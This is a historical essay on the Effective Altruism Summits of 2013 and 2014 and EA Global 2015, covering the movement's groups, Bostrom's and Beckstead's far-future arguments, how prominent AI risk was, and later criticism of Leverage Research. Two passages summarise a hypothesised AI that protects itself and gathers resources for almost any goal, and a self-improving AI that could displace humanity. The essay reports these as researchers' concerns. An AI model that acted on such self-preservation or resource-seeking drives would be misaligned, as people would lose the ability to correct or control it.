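# The Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014, EA Global 2015, and the Rise of AI Risk

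## Which communities met at these conferences, and what did each bring?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. Its first big gatherings were the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014, which Leverage Research, Geoff Anders's research organisation, ran in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2015 the Summit became EA Global, with conferences on Google's campus in Mountain View, in Oxford and in Melbourne. The Google conference set off a public dispute about AI risk, which is the risk that AI systems more capable than people cause a catastrophe, above all by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Critics thought the subject had become too prominent in the movement. Whether they were right depends partly on how prominent AI risk already was in early 2013, before the first Summit.

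The movement's name was still new at the first summit in 2013. In late 2011, seventeen people connected with two Oxford charities voted to call the legal body that would hold both the "Centre for Effective Altruism". According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, they did not intend the Centre to have a public face, but the phrase caught on anyway. Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* considered alternatives such as "smart giving" and "optimal philanthropy". At the end of February 2013, he added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

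### The groups in early 2013

GiveWell evaluates charities for donors. Two former investment analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded it in 2007. Its staff vetted promising charities through phone calls, document requests, a site visit and a cost-effectiveness analysis, and very few completed the process. In mid-2013 it recommended three: the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets; GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households; and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms. GiveWell (2013) reported in its yearly self-evaluation that it had finished moving from New York to San Francisco by February, into an office it shared with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It had five full-time staff. Donors had given over $8.5 million on its advice in 2012, up from a little over $5 million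 the year before. GiveWell Labs, its side project for research on other causes, had progressed more slowly than hoped. It grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

The Oxford groups wanted to change how people gave and worked. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched it with Bernadette Young in November 2009. Ord had worked out that by living modestly on a professor's salary he could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness, at roughly £24 each. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good. Its best-known early idea was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an umbrella organization, allowed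 both groups to hire staff.

CEA also took in The Life You Can Save, which is named after a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and asks for a smaller pledge to charities that fight global poverty. Another CEA project, Effective Animal Activism, soon renamed Animal Charity Evaluators, set out to evaluate animal charities the way GiveWell evaluated poverty charities. It recommended two, The Humane League and Vegan Outreach.

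The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 30 January 2013, was in Berkeley, across the bay from GiveWell. MIRI (2013) described its mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Its supporters came largely from the rationalist community, a group connected through the blog LessWrong who study how to reason and make better decisions. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in the Bay Area, had recently split off from MIRI to teach reasoning and habit techniques in workshops.

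MIRI was a small operation. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* announced a winter fundraiser that would raise at most $230,000, including matching funds. This sum and GiveWell's $8.5 million give a fair idea of where the movement's money was going, although one fundraiser is not a year's income and GiveWell's money went to other charities.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) within days of the first Summit. It listed the movement's areas in rough order of size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" work on the movement itself (recruitment, career advice, and research on which causes to choose), the far future, and animal suffering. He knew of only one organisation working on animal suffering. Muehlhauser had good reason to rank his own cause, the far future, highly, so his placing it third is decent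 evidence that it ranked no higher.

These groups were less separate than a list of organisations suggests. In a 2016 keynote, Ord and MacAskill described their first conversation, in an Oxford graveyard in 2009. Ord talked about intestinal worms, the animal suffering behind different foods, and existential risk, and on that last subject MacAskill "thought he was literally insane". Ord was then working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, and he told the LessWrong circle about GiveWell. Nick Beckstead, whose thesis is discussed below, had been research director of Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and sat on CEA's board. Some of the people who built the poverty side of the movement had therefore been concerned about human extinction from the start, rather than taking up the concern from Californians in 2013.

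### Why the far future might outweigh everything else

These groups all reasoned in terms of expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives is equal to saving five for certain. Charity evaluators can use this method to assess bed nets, but it gives much stranger results when applied to the whole future of humanity.

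In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed in developing technology. Our local supercluster has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point outweighs a delay of over ten million years.

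Bostrom calls the danger of never getting there existential risk, which he defines as a risk that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Even a plague that killed nine in ten people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild.

Beckstead turned the argument into a doctoral thesis, which he submitted at Rutgers University in May 2013, weeks before the first Summit. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, offers a sum that needs no galaxies full of people:

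- Give humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years.
- If it does, give it at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out.
- The expected length of the future is then at least 1% × 1% × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years.
- Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years.

The tiny cut in risk is worth a hundred extra centuries, whereas even making the present century go twice as well for everyone is worth only one.

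The result depends on the two 1% figures, which Beckstead defends as reasonable betting odds, not measurements. If each were 0.01% instead, the expected future would shrink to about a million years. The one-in-a-million cut in risk would then be worth only one year, far less than the ordinary triumph. The calculation also compares things humanity as a whole might do, such as tracking asteroids or watching for epidemics, not what a donor could achieve with a thousand dollars. Beckstead wrote that he did not have great confidence in his thesis, but thought that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

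The arithmetic also assumes what Beckstead calls risk neutrality, which means that an uncertain prospect is worth exactly its expected value, however long the odds. Under this rule, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any guaranteed good, a puzzle usually called Pascal's mugging. Beckstead spent two chapters on a version of it and said he had no solution.

In conversation, Muehlhauser most often met a different objection. On a "person-affecting" view, morality is about making people better off, and nobody is made worse off by never being born, so it is no loss if the galaxies stay empty. Bostrom had worked out what this view implies if nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. That is terrible, but of the same order as world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk becomes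 one very important cause among several, and a donor has to look at the details.

In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013), Beckstead replied that the strict form of the view implausibly implies that extinction hardly matters except for its effect on people already alive. He also objected that milder forms, which give future people some weight but less than present people, favour a health programme for today's toddlers over one that would protect more toddlers a few years from now. These are good replies to the strict view, but they are weaker against someone who thinks preventing misery is urgent and creating extra happy people is not.

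Muehlhauser originally wrote in his own post that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones "and therefore" think nearly all potential value lies in the far future. The second claim does not follow from the first, since someone can care equally about everybody who will ever live and still see no need to fill the universe with people. Muehlhauser removed the "therefore" after a reader pointed out the error.

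Accepting the argument did not settle what to work on, either, and people who would soon share a house for a week disagreed about it. Beckstead thought that ordinary good works have lasting effects, because healthier and richer people speed up progress, and that these effects might matter enormously. His argument could therefore still support poverty relief. He had lowered his rating of animal advocacy because he expected reducing suffering on factory farms to have very little effect on the far future. Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano granted for the sake of argument that nearly all value lies in the far future, but still thought nearer-term work might be the better way to secure it.

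The argument was still being made in 2021, when *The Case for Strong Longtermism* named Bostrom and Beckstead as forerunners. Bostrom had spoken at EA Global in 2015 about what is lost when technology is delayed.

### What AI risk meant, and where its proponents had met before

The far-future argument does not single out AI. Beckstead's examples of existential risks were extreme climate change, future bioterrorism, nuclear war and dangerous new technologies in general. The case for MIRI's work also depends on the empirical claims that AI smarter than people is coming, that it would be dangerous by default, and that research done now could help.

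The Singularity Institute had been making the first two claims since 2000. It expected that within the next hundred years somebody would build an AI that could improve itself and manufacture its own robots. Such a system could displace humanity without malice by using up things people need to live, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space. The Institute told its supporters that nobody could say with confidence whether such AI was near or far off. Its remedy was "Friendly AI", mostly mathematical research towards systems with safe goals. In November 2012, four people, including Christiano, met in Berkeley for a week to work on one problem in this research.

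Before 2013 these people had their own conference, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and ran it every year until 2012. Singularity University (2012), a separate teaching organisation in Silicon Valley, announced on 6 December that it had bought the event. It planned to expand the Summit, with AI and robotics as one track alongside energy, biotechnology, medicine and others, and to co-produce it with the Institute in some later years. The Institute put most of the proceeds from the sale into a fund for a Friendly AI team. Muehlhauser told supporters that after twelve years spent largely on movement-building, the Institute had done enough of it and would now turn to research.

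The people most worried about AI gave up their main public meeting less than seven months before the first EA Summit opened. Neither party to the sale linked it to effective altruism, and the timing need not have been planned. But some of the same people took part in the 2013 Summit, including Thiel, who gave a keynote.

### The conferences, 2013 to 2015

The dates here come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*. A commenter in the EA Forum's *July Open Thread* credits Leverage Research with both Summits.

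| Event | Dates | Place | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Summit 2013 | 30 June to 6 July 2013 | San Francisco Bay Area | Leverage Research |
| EA Summit 2014 | 2 to 3 August 2014, after a retreat from 27 July to 1 August | San Francisco Bay Area | Leverage Research |
| EA Global 2015 | 31 July to 2 August 2015 | Google campus, Mountain View | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| EA Global 2015 | 2015 | Oxford | Centre for Effective Altruism |
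| EA Global 2015 | 2015 | Melbourne | Centre for Effective Altruism |

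## What happened at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013?

From Sunday 30 June to Saturday 6 July 2013, people from nearly all of these groups lived together in the Bay Area. Leverage Research hosted them in a house, with a second house down the road for sleeping, and filled the days with talks and training. The fullest account comes from Holly Morgan of The Life You Can Save, who had helped start both that charity and Giving What We Can while she was a philosophy student in Oxford. In *Effective Altruism Summit*, her diary of the week for the charity's blog, Morgan counted "75 other effective altruists" in the house. Some speakers came only for a session.

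Morgan's diary is lively but incomplete. After the second day she noted that she needed more than three hours' sleep a night. She slept through Tuesday's opening sessions and all of Saturday's. For the rest of Tuesday, she described useful habits she had seen and left the content of the talks to other bloggers. Her posts may therefore omit subjects that were on the programme, which matters for AI risk in particular.

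Sunday began with icebreakers, after which eight organisations introduced themselves: Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save, The High Impact Network, Effective Animal Activism, 80,000 Hours, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage Research. Four were CEA projects. Leverage, the summit's host, also organised The High Impact Network, a set of student groups. Only MIRI worked mainly on AI. GiveWell did not introduce itself that day, though Karnofsky spoke on the Tuesday. People unaffiliated with any organisation also attended, according to *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), the announcement of the following year's event.

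### Three days of rationality training

Morgan divided the week roughly into "effective altruism days" and "rationality days". CFAR had three of the seven days (Monday, Wednesday and Thursday) and taught 11 sessions from its usual workshops. Most of what Morgan describes in detail comes from CFAR's days.

The exercise Morgan enjoyed most was Comfort Zone Expansion. Participants picked activities suited to their own inhibitions, then warmed up with improvisation games and stories from earlier outings. CFAR then took them to a shopping mall, where they split up. One man taught a stranger to play chess. Somebody persuaded ten people to form a massage train, and another participant offered to scratch people's new phones so that they could stop worrying about the first scratch. Morgan spoke to about ten strangers but never got as far as asking any of them to pledge money to charity, and she lost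 $80 to salespeople.

Another session, "delegating to yourself", dealt with procrastination. Participants learned to think of their future selves as colleagues and to put a task off only if their future self would be better placed to do it, for example by knowing more, being less tired or being nearer the supermarket. The instructors compared procrastination, in which a person relies on their future self to act, to the bystander effect, in which each member of a crowd fails to help because someone else might.

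"Offline habit training" meant rehearsing a trigger and a response together for about ten minutes until the response came automatically. Morgan's example was a person who wants to make a habit of talking to street fundraisers about effective charities. He walks up and down a street where several are working. Each time he sees a clipboard, he imagines it is a wad of donations the fundraiser is about to burn, and that only a conversation can stop it.

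Leverage's Geoff Anders, who had taken a CFAR workshop in July 2012, explained why the summit spent three days on rationality training. He wrote that rationality was an essential part of effective altruism, and that many of CFAR's tools could each raise a person's effectiveness "by 10% or more". If everyone went home with one new tool, he argued, the movement's expected impact would rise significantly. For 76 people, a lasting 10% gain would be like adding seven or eight full-time altruists, a very good result for three days. But Anders gave no measurements to support the 10% figure, and CFAR published his statement in a post that recommended its own classes.

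His argument also works for any cause. A campaigner against factory farming who stops procrastinating becomes more effective, for example. It would therefore be a mistake to count CFAR's three days as time spent on AI risk. CFAR had grown out of MIRI, but none of the sessions Morgan describes concerned AI.

The training reflected who was in the house. Morgan met many people who had come to effective altruism through LessWrong, and she wrote that the movement had nearly been named "rational altruism". One participant, who gave a talk on community building, went further than Anders. He argued that a student organiser should found a rationality and self-improvement club that is also an effective altruism club, not the reverse. Such a club, he said, attracts people who do not yet see themselves as saving the world, and they can pick up the altruism from other members. He thought it was too easy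 to win approval in an altruism club for sounding altruistic. His own group opened each meeting with members' successes from the past week and closed with goals for the next, so that people won approval for getting things done.

If other organisers followed this advice, newcomers would reach effective altruism through the community that worried most about AI. But this was only one speaker's plan, and there were other routes, such as Morgan's from Oxford philosophy.

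### Singer, Thiel and the Tuesday talks

Peter Singer spoke by Skype on the Sunday evening about building a movement, and Morgan took three lessons from the talk. The first concerned Singer's best-known argument, that someone who would ruin good clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond should make similar sacrifices for children dying of poverty far away. The argument requires at least one charity that demonstrably saves lives, and Morgan thought GiveWell's research had shown that the Against Malaria Foundation was one. The second lesson was that newcomers do not think like effective altruists and need the ideas in accessible form, and the third was that the movement should avoid infighting.

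The pond argument applies far better to bed nets than to AI research. In 2013 nobody could show that AI safety research had saved anyone, and the case for it rested on how much was at stake. Both arguments imply that people should give up a good deal for strangers, but they require different kinds of evidence, and the two camps would keep disagreeing about this.

Peter Thiel came on the Monday evening. He had helped to found the Singularity Summit and, as Morgan noted, had funded some of the groups present. He argued that the world needed technological progress (going "from 0 to 1") more than globalisation, by which he meant copying useful things that already exist (going "from 1 to many"). He thought inventing something new would yield more value.

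This thesis was awkward for much of his audience. Handing out bed nets and deworming pills is a very clear case of "from 1 to many", and GiveWell's recommendations rested on evidence that these existing technologies work. The talk, as Morgan reports it, was also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed.

Morgan asked Thiel why technological progress was good at all. She thought it probably was, but it had also put an unprecedented number of animals into factory farms, and the harm might outweigh the good. Thiel replied that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including people in the developing world. His reply addresses concern for the poor but not her question about animals, though he may have said more than she wrote down.

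Tuesday 2 July was the main effective altruism day. It opened with sessions on the movement's distinctive ideas. Morgan missed these sessions, and she told readers to look up expected value calculations, "replaceability" and "multipliers". Replaceability means that if somebody else would have done your job nearly as well, your contribution is only the difference between your work and theirs. A multiplier is a way to make a dollar do more good, for example by spending it to persuade others to give several.

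The mathematician Andrew Critch then offered to talk about Bayesian updating (how far to revise a belief given new evidence), arguments, or scientific evidence, and used a show of hands to decide how to divide his hour. Morgan counted roughly 12 hands for Bayesian updating, 6 for arguments and 7 for scientific evidence. Since people could vote more than once, at most about a third of the household voted, so even this talk, on the movement's main day, may not have reached everyone.

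Rob Wiblin spoke on the value of research into which causes to choose. Morgan liked his line that the keys are unlikely to be under the lamppost, but that it sometimes makes sense to start looking there. The line refers to an old joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a street light because he can see there. Applied to charity, it suggests that the most important causes are probably not the ones with the best data, though the ones with the best data may be a sensible place to start. A donor could take this both as a defence of GiveWell's early work and as a reason to move on from it.

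Wiblin also asked the audience why it might turn out to be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on choosing causes. He collected their answers and had them vote on which were serious risks. That is a large share of the movement, and the fact that he thought the figure worth discussing shows how unsettled the choice of causes still was.

Holden Karnofsky spoke about GiveWell, but Morgan says almost nothing about the content of his talk. She admired how he numbered the raised hands and took questions in that order, so that nobody had to keep an arm in the air. Afterwards the host, Nevin Freeman, suggested three ways the audience could help him.

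### AI and existential risk on the programme

There was a talk about AI on the same Tuesday, but Morgan's posts hardly show that the subject came up, perhaps because she was writing for the blog of a charity that fights poverty. She names MIRI among the eight organisations and mentions "high-impact technology and science" as one approach among several.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a talk in Oakland titled "Positive Intelligent Technologies". He had been arguing for some years that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. The abstract on his website, *Effective Altruism Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2013), describes these "basic rational drives" and techniques for promoting good effects and preventing bad ones. He expected the effects of such systems to be hugely positive or unexpectedly negative, depending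 on how people design them. His argument was close to MIRI's but more hopeful in tone.

The EA Forum's history of the movement lists Singer, Thiel, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn as the keynote speakers. Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype, and in 2012 he had co-founded a centre in Cambridge to study existential risk. A video of his keynote went online that November. Morgan does not mention the keynote in her posts on the first five days or the last, so he may have spoken on the Friday, or on the Saturday while she was asleep. His selection shows that the organisers wanted someone from the existential risk side in a prominent slot. Tallinn and Thiel, half of the keynote speakers, both had ties to the circle that worried about AI, although Thiel used his keynote to argue for more technology.

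Karnofsky's keynote stayed in circulation longer than most of the week's talks. *List of Introductory EA Presentations* included it among videos for newcomers, next to a short film by Singer and a lecture by the astronomer Martin Rees on whether this will be the Earth's last century. Karnofsky also discussed existential risk during the Summit, either on stage or off it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, told him six months later that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the Summit. In that exchange, recorded in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks generally and saw little point in sharply separating those that would end humanity's prospects from those that might not.

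GiveWell's co-founder may have put it differently in July, but he was already working on the question that summer. The EA Forum page *Show me the harm* lists his essay *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, dated 18 July 2013, twelve days after the Summit closed. He was thinking about catastrophe before the conferences grew large, though in terms that MIRI did not share.

### Muehlhauser's four focus areas

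Muehlhauser posted "Four focus areas of effective altruism" on LessWrong on 8 July, two days after the Summit. He wrote that it had been a pleasure to see all the major strands of the movement in one place, and set out to explain what they had in common.

He answered that effective altruists share a way of thinking. They care equally about people wherever they live, judge causes by their consequences, and try to do as much good as they can. They tend to think scientifically and quantitatively, and they are willing to change their careers or their giving as a result. He named no causes in this description and listed the four areas afterwards, ranked by size.

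Muehlhauser's first heading, poverty reduction, included health and education. He expected some people in this area to move on to economic or political change, and pointed out that China's economic reforms had lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Such changes are harder to evaluate than bed nets, but GiveWell Labs was beginning to look at them.

Meta work was second. Muehlhauser included 80,000 Hours, Leverage and CFAR in this category. CFAR officially only taught rationality, but he considered it deeply embedded in the movement. Because CFAR had its origins in MIRI, he could have counted it with the far future instead. Putting it under meta work affected the ranking somewhat by making his own area look smaller.

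The far future was third, and it covered more than AI. Muehlhauser mentioned NASA's search for dangerous asteroids and research on worst-case climate change and nuclear war as related efforts by people outside the movement. Animal suffering came fourth, on the grounds that animals vastly outnumber humans and a growing number of scientists believe that many of them consciously suffer.

He ended by urging people from different strands, who had learned from one another at the Summit, to go out of their way to keep doing so, whichever causes they favoured. Morgan's seven takeaways included optimism about the groups working together and a wish to spend more effort on preventing personal conflicts. On the first evening, Singer had also warned against infighting. That several people raised the subject suggests they could already see where quarrels might start.

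Muehlhauser's post described the movement fairly accurately. The first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, let people name several causes. According to the EA Forum's history, 71% supported work on global poverty, 54% chose at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk, and 51% supported meta work. Muehlhauser had also put poverty first. He had ranked meta work second, though the survey put it just behind the far future group, so he doesn't seem to have exaggerated support for his own cause.

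But listing four causes also defines which causes belong. Muehlhauser considered adding environmentalism as a fifth and decided against it. He wrote that the environmental movement was large, but that he knew of few effective altruists who had looked closely at the four areas and still thought the environment most important. The people on his list had influenced one another and had considered all four areas. This is a sensible way to describe a circle of acquaintances, but it means that a cause was included because people in that circle, which had just spent a week in Leverage's house, already favoured it.

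One LessWrong reader objected along these lines, complaining that politics was missing even though some improvements were easy to imagine, such as letting voters approve of as many candidates as they like. He suspected that rationalists avoided politics because progress is hard to measure and arguments turn nasty. He also asked whether Muehlhauser meant to say what effective altruists did or what they should do, which would require starting from more basic principles. The objection is a good one. The post modestly called its focus areas "popular", but this only partly answers the objection, since newcomers were likely to read the post as a guide to what the movement was for.

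Some of them certainly encountered the post that way. The *EA Handbook*, published in April 2015, reprinted it as a chapter in its part on choosing causes, after an essay on preventing human extinction and one by Singer on speciesism. The head of MIRI had written the overview two days after a house party, and it was now introductory reading that presented the far future as one of the movement's standard causes.

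In August 2013, Karnofsky (2013) wrote in *Effective altruism* that the staff of GiveWell, the largest organisation on the list, were proud to be part of the "nascent" movement. He too defined it by its method, as the attempt to do as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour. People who agreed on the method could still disagree about MIRI. The *Timeline of effective altruism* records that Peter Hurford published three posts on LessWrong in July and August questioning work on existential risk and the far future. In the first he argued that readers should be sceptical of unproven causes, and in the second he asked how MIRI knew that it had a medium probability of success.

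## How did the 2014 Summit differ, and how did it become EA Global?

Leverage split the 2014 event in two. A small group met at the Effective Altruism Retreat from 27 July to 1 August, much as the 2013 household had done. The Summit became a weekend conference in Berkeley on 2 and 3 August. In *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014), the organisers expected 175 people, more than twice as many as in 2013, and called it the movement's largest gathering to date. They still had places to fill at the time, so the final attendance may have differed.

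A full-price ticket cost $600. One LessWrong reader thought this was a lot compared with what else the money could buy, and another replied that most business and non-profit summits easily cost more than $2,000. The organisers offered discounts and promised that none of the organisations involved would profit. If all 175 people had paid full price, ticket sales would have come to $105,000.

Applicants had to answer free-response questions. One applicant who asked how much effort to put into them was told, in the comments on *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, that space was limited and the organisers had to be "pretty selective". A month before the event, however, only the Retreat was full. The organisers still wanted people for the weekend, especially newcomers who did not yet work on effective altruism full-time. Selection therefore probably mattered more at the Retreat.

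The organisers named nine groups that would send people. Two of them, the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly and Bostrom's research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, had not been among the eight that introduced themselves in 2013. None of the nine was an animal charity, but the Summit's website listed Animal Charity Evaluators under a name it had already dropped.

### Existential risk at the 2014 events

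MIRI (2014) reported that its staff gave four talks across the Retreat and the Summit, joined a panel, and held office hours. Muehlhauser gave an introduction to the institute and a talk called "Steering the Future of AI". Yudkowsky's talks were "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations" and "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing". The first title suggests that he was arguing for the moral premise behind the far-future case before asking anyone to accept claims about AI.

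MIRI had a busier schedule at these two events than it is known to have had in 2013. But the events lasted eight days in total, and MIRI did not say how many talks other groups gave, so its list cannot show what share of the programme was about AI. One attendee later wrote, in *Has their been an evaluation of the impact of EA Global yet*, that the Summit seemed to have introduced people to new causes and changed some minds about which to support, but did not say which causes gained support.

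The announcement on LessWrong made a stronger claim, that "more than ever, rationality and existential risk reduction are part of" the movement, "and so" the writer was glad to tell LessWrong about the Summit. This presents existential risk as a reason for rationalists to come. The organisers also announced the Summit to effective altruists in nearly the same words, but without that sentence. That version invited people who were new to the movement and wanted to meet the community, while the LessWrong version invited people who wanted to join a community that uses rationality to improve the world.

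Writing different invitations for different readers is harmless, but it makes the sentence poor evidence of how much the movement had changed, since the author was advertising and gave no figures. There is also no earlier survey to compare with the one from 2014. The sentence is better evidence about recruitment, because it shows that the organisers wanted more rationalists at the Summit and expected existential risk to attract them.

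### Peter Thiel and Leverage Research

Thiel probably gave a second keynote in 2014. Two participants in an online discussion years later said that he spoke that year, and one of them called him the only keynote speaker. The evidence for his 2013 talk is much better, because Morgan wrote about it that same week. The online discussion also began with a mistaken claim that Thiel had been the only keynote speaker in 2013, when he was one of four. Neither participant described the 2014 talk, so it can't be counted as evidence for or against AI's place in the programme.

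The participant who called Thiel the sole keynote speaker said that Thiel had been a major donor to Leverage and MIRI for several years, and that AI was what mainly drew him to the movement. By this account, he had stopped giving to MIRI by 2015 because he did not share its pessimism about advanced AI, but he continued to fund Leverage. This is one person's reading of Thiel's motives, and he may have had others. A community organiser from Vancouver who had met Anders in 2014 also named Thiel as Leverage's donor at the time, in a comment on *Leverage Research*, an anonymous critique posted on the EA Forum in 2018.

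Leverage was an odd organisation to run the movement's main conference. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined it in 2019 after running CEA, described its early years in the same discussion. It began in 2011 as an attempt to work out what people should do to improve the world. Leverage wanted its researchers to follow their interests, and they ruled out almost nothing. They looked into drugs meant to improve thinking, experimented with sleeping in several short stretches a day, and studied the causes of the Dark Ages and the origins of Newtonian physics.

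Over time, psychology became Leverage's main focus. Anders had developed a model of the mind called Connection Theory before he founded Leverage, and his staff tested its assumptions and built techniques on it. In one technique, called "charting", a trainer helps a person map why they hold certain beliefs and which of their actions follow from them. Leverage hoped that people who understood their own minds could remove whatever was holding them back. One critic called the theory incomplete, methodologically flawed and in conflict with established science.

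The work was cheap by the standards of research institutes. According to the 2018 critique, Leverage spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016 and an associated institute spent another $310,000, or about $470,000 a year in total. Leverage did not ask ordinary effective altruists for donations. Anders wrote in 2018 that he considered Leverage an "EA-friendly" organisation rather than an effective altruism organisation. He said it employed many effective altruists and contributed to their causes, mainly by building the movement.

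Anders justified that emphasis by saying that movement building is very valuable. He thought it made Leverage compare well with an average charity, even if its research was worth nothing and even after subtracting the good its staff could have done at other organisations. He conceded that on those assumptions a donor would do better to fund movement building alone. Movement building also had a more practical benefit for Leverage, which recruited at the movement's events. Anders said so openly, though he added that most effective altruists would be better off working elsewhere.

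One commenter did the same calculation and got a negative answer. He guessed that Leverage spent about 3% of its time on movement building, and argued that if more than 3% of its staff would otherwise have worked for effective altruism organisations, Leverage was taking more from the movement than it gave. This assumes that an hour spent organising a Summit was worth no more than any other hour of work in the movement, which is hard to believe because the Summits started its main conference series. However, somebody else might have started one. The Oxford groups had the staff and the motive, and they took over the series within months of the second Summit.

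### The move to the Centre for Effective Altruism

In *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations*, published on 11 December 2014, Niel Bowerman (2014) asked readers to fund EA Outreach, a project within CEA. Its plans for 2015 included EA Global, which he described as "a reimagining of last year's EA Summit" with three linked conferences on three continents. The second Summit had ended four months earlier.

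EA Outreach was Bowerman and MacAskill's main project. In *Effective altruism outreach plans*, Bowerman set out a four-stage strategy for building the movement, based on a model he had used as a volunteer working on energy and environment policy for President Obama. The team also had two books to promote in 2015, one by MacAskill and one by Singer. Bowerman hoped to make effective altruism so well known that anyone hosting a media discussion of charity would feel obliged to include its point of view.

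The 2013 Summit had mostly brought together people who were already involved, and the 2014 organisers had begun to look for newcomers. EA Global was part of a publicity campaign. In *Save the date for EA Global in August*, the organisers wrote that each event had a few hundred places, for a movement of several thousand people and for "the other groups we'll be marketing to". They had also dropped the idea of holding all three conferences at once, and instead spread them over a month and encouraged people to attend more than one.

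It is unclear who first suggested the handover. Anders wrote in 2018 that Leverage "handed off" the series to CEA, that CEA renamed it, and that Leverage "helped out operationally" in 2015. He had an interest in claiming credit, but his account fits what Bowerman wrote at the time. He did not explain why Leverage gave up its most successful project.

"Operationally" suggests logistics more than the choice of speakers, although Anders gave no details. *Effective Altruism Outreach winter fundraiser* later described EA Outreach as the team behind EA Global, so CEA appears to have been responsible for the 2015 programmes. In the dispute over the Google conference, this counts against the idea that AI became prominent there because a Bay Area group with Thiel's money was in charge. MacAskill, one of the two people leading the new team, had co-founded Giving What We Can to fight poverty.

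### Later criticism of Leverage

By 2018 many effective altruists distrusted Leverage. *Leverage Research*, an anonymous critique, estimated that Leverage had used more than 100 person-years of work, an average of about 13 a year, and had little to show for it. Leverage's website had seven blog posts. A defender objected that the critique gave no calculation for the 100 person-years. Gregory, a sceptic who dismissed rumours that Leverage was "shady", still thought it had achieved extraordinarily little for an organisation that had existed for most of a decade and had several full-time staff.

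Other complaints concerned recruitment. The critic wrote that Leverage had mapped the minds of many prospective staff and donors, and had sent people to the movement's events with lists of whom to recruit. Anders replied that people had asked for the mapping and had usually watched and corrected the maps as they were made. Anders added that Leverage kept the sessions confidential and had stopped making full maps in 2015. Hesketh-Rowe later confirmed that the lists existed. Neither of them thought it wrong to seek out promising recruits.

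Two applicants to the Pareto Fellowship, a programme that Leverage organised with another group after the Summits, described going through an introspection exercise called "belief reporting". Interviewers taught one of them the technique during a call, then asked for unfiltered thoughts about humanity's future and let the applicant ramble without asking any follow-up questions. The applicant felt "humiliated and manipulated" afterwards. The other found the exercise extremely disconcerting.

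Several commenters compared Leverage to a cult. One said that four former interns or staff members had done the same. The organiser from Vancouver dismissed this as hearsay because nobody had supplied details. A former student volunteer for The High Impact Network remembered Leverage's role in the network as "professional and thoughtful" and had noticed nothing cultish, though Connection Theory had seemed a bit weird. The argument resumed in 2021 after a former employee published a first-person account.

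Leverage had made matters worse by having its old website removed from the Wayback Machine, the public archive of web pages. Hesketh-Rowe said that people had been using old documents to support conspiracy theories, and admitted that the removal only led to more such theories. Anders apologised in 2018 for the lack of openness and promised a fuller explanation within about a week, but then changed his mind and invited people to email him.

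Little of this is about how Leverage ran the Summits. The critic listed them among Leverage's larger outputs, and the complaints in that discussion concern other programmes or Leverage's general conduct. The point about recruitment is the most relevant, because a host who reads the applications and decides whom to invite is very well placed to find future staff. This may have been part of why Leverage ran the Summits. But nobody in that discussion described being pressured at the 2013 or 2014 event or accused Leverage of choosing talks to promote AI.

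### The revived Summit of 2018

The critic had posted a week before a new EA Summit to warn people who were considering going. Paradigm Academy, a for-profit training company that Anders ran alongside Leverage, had incubated the event. In *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit*, Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe (2018) explained why CEA had given the event $10,000. Two organisers, Peter Buckley and Mindy McTeigue, had come to them in late June, worried that the movement was becoming too reluctant to act and had slowed its community building. Buckley had previously worked at CEA and helped organise EA Global 2015.

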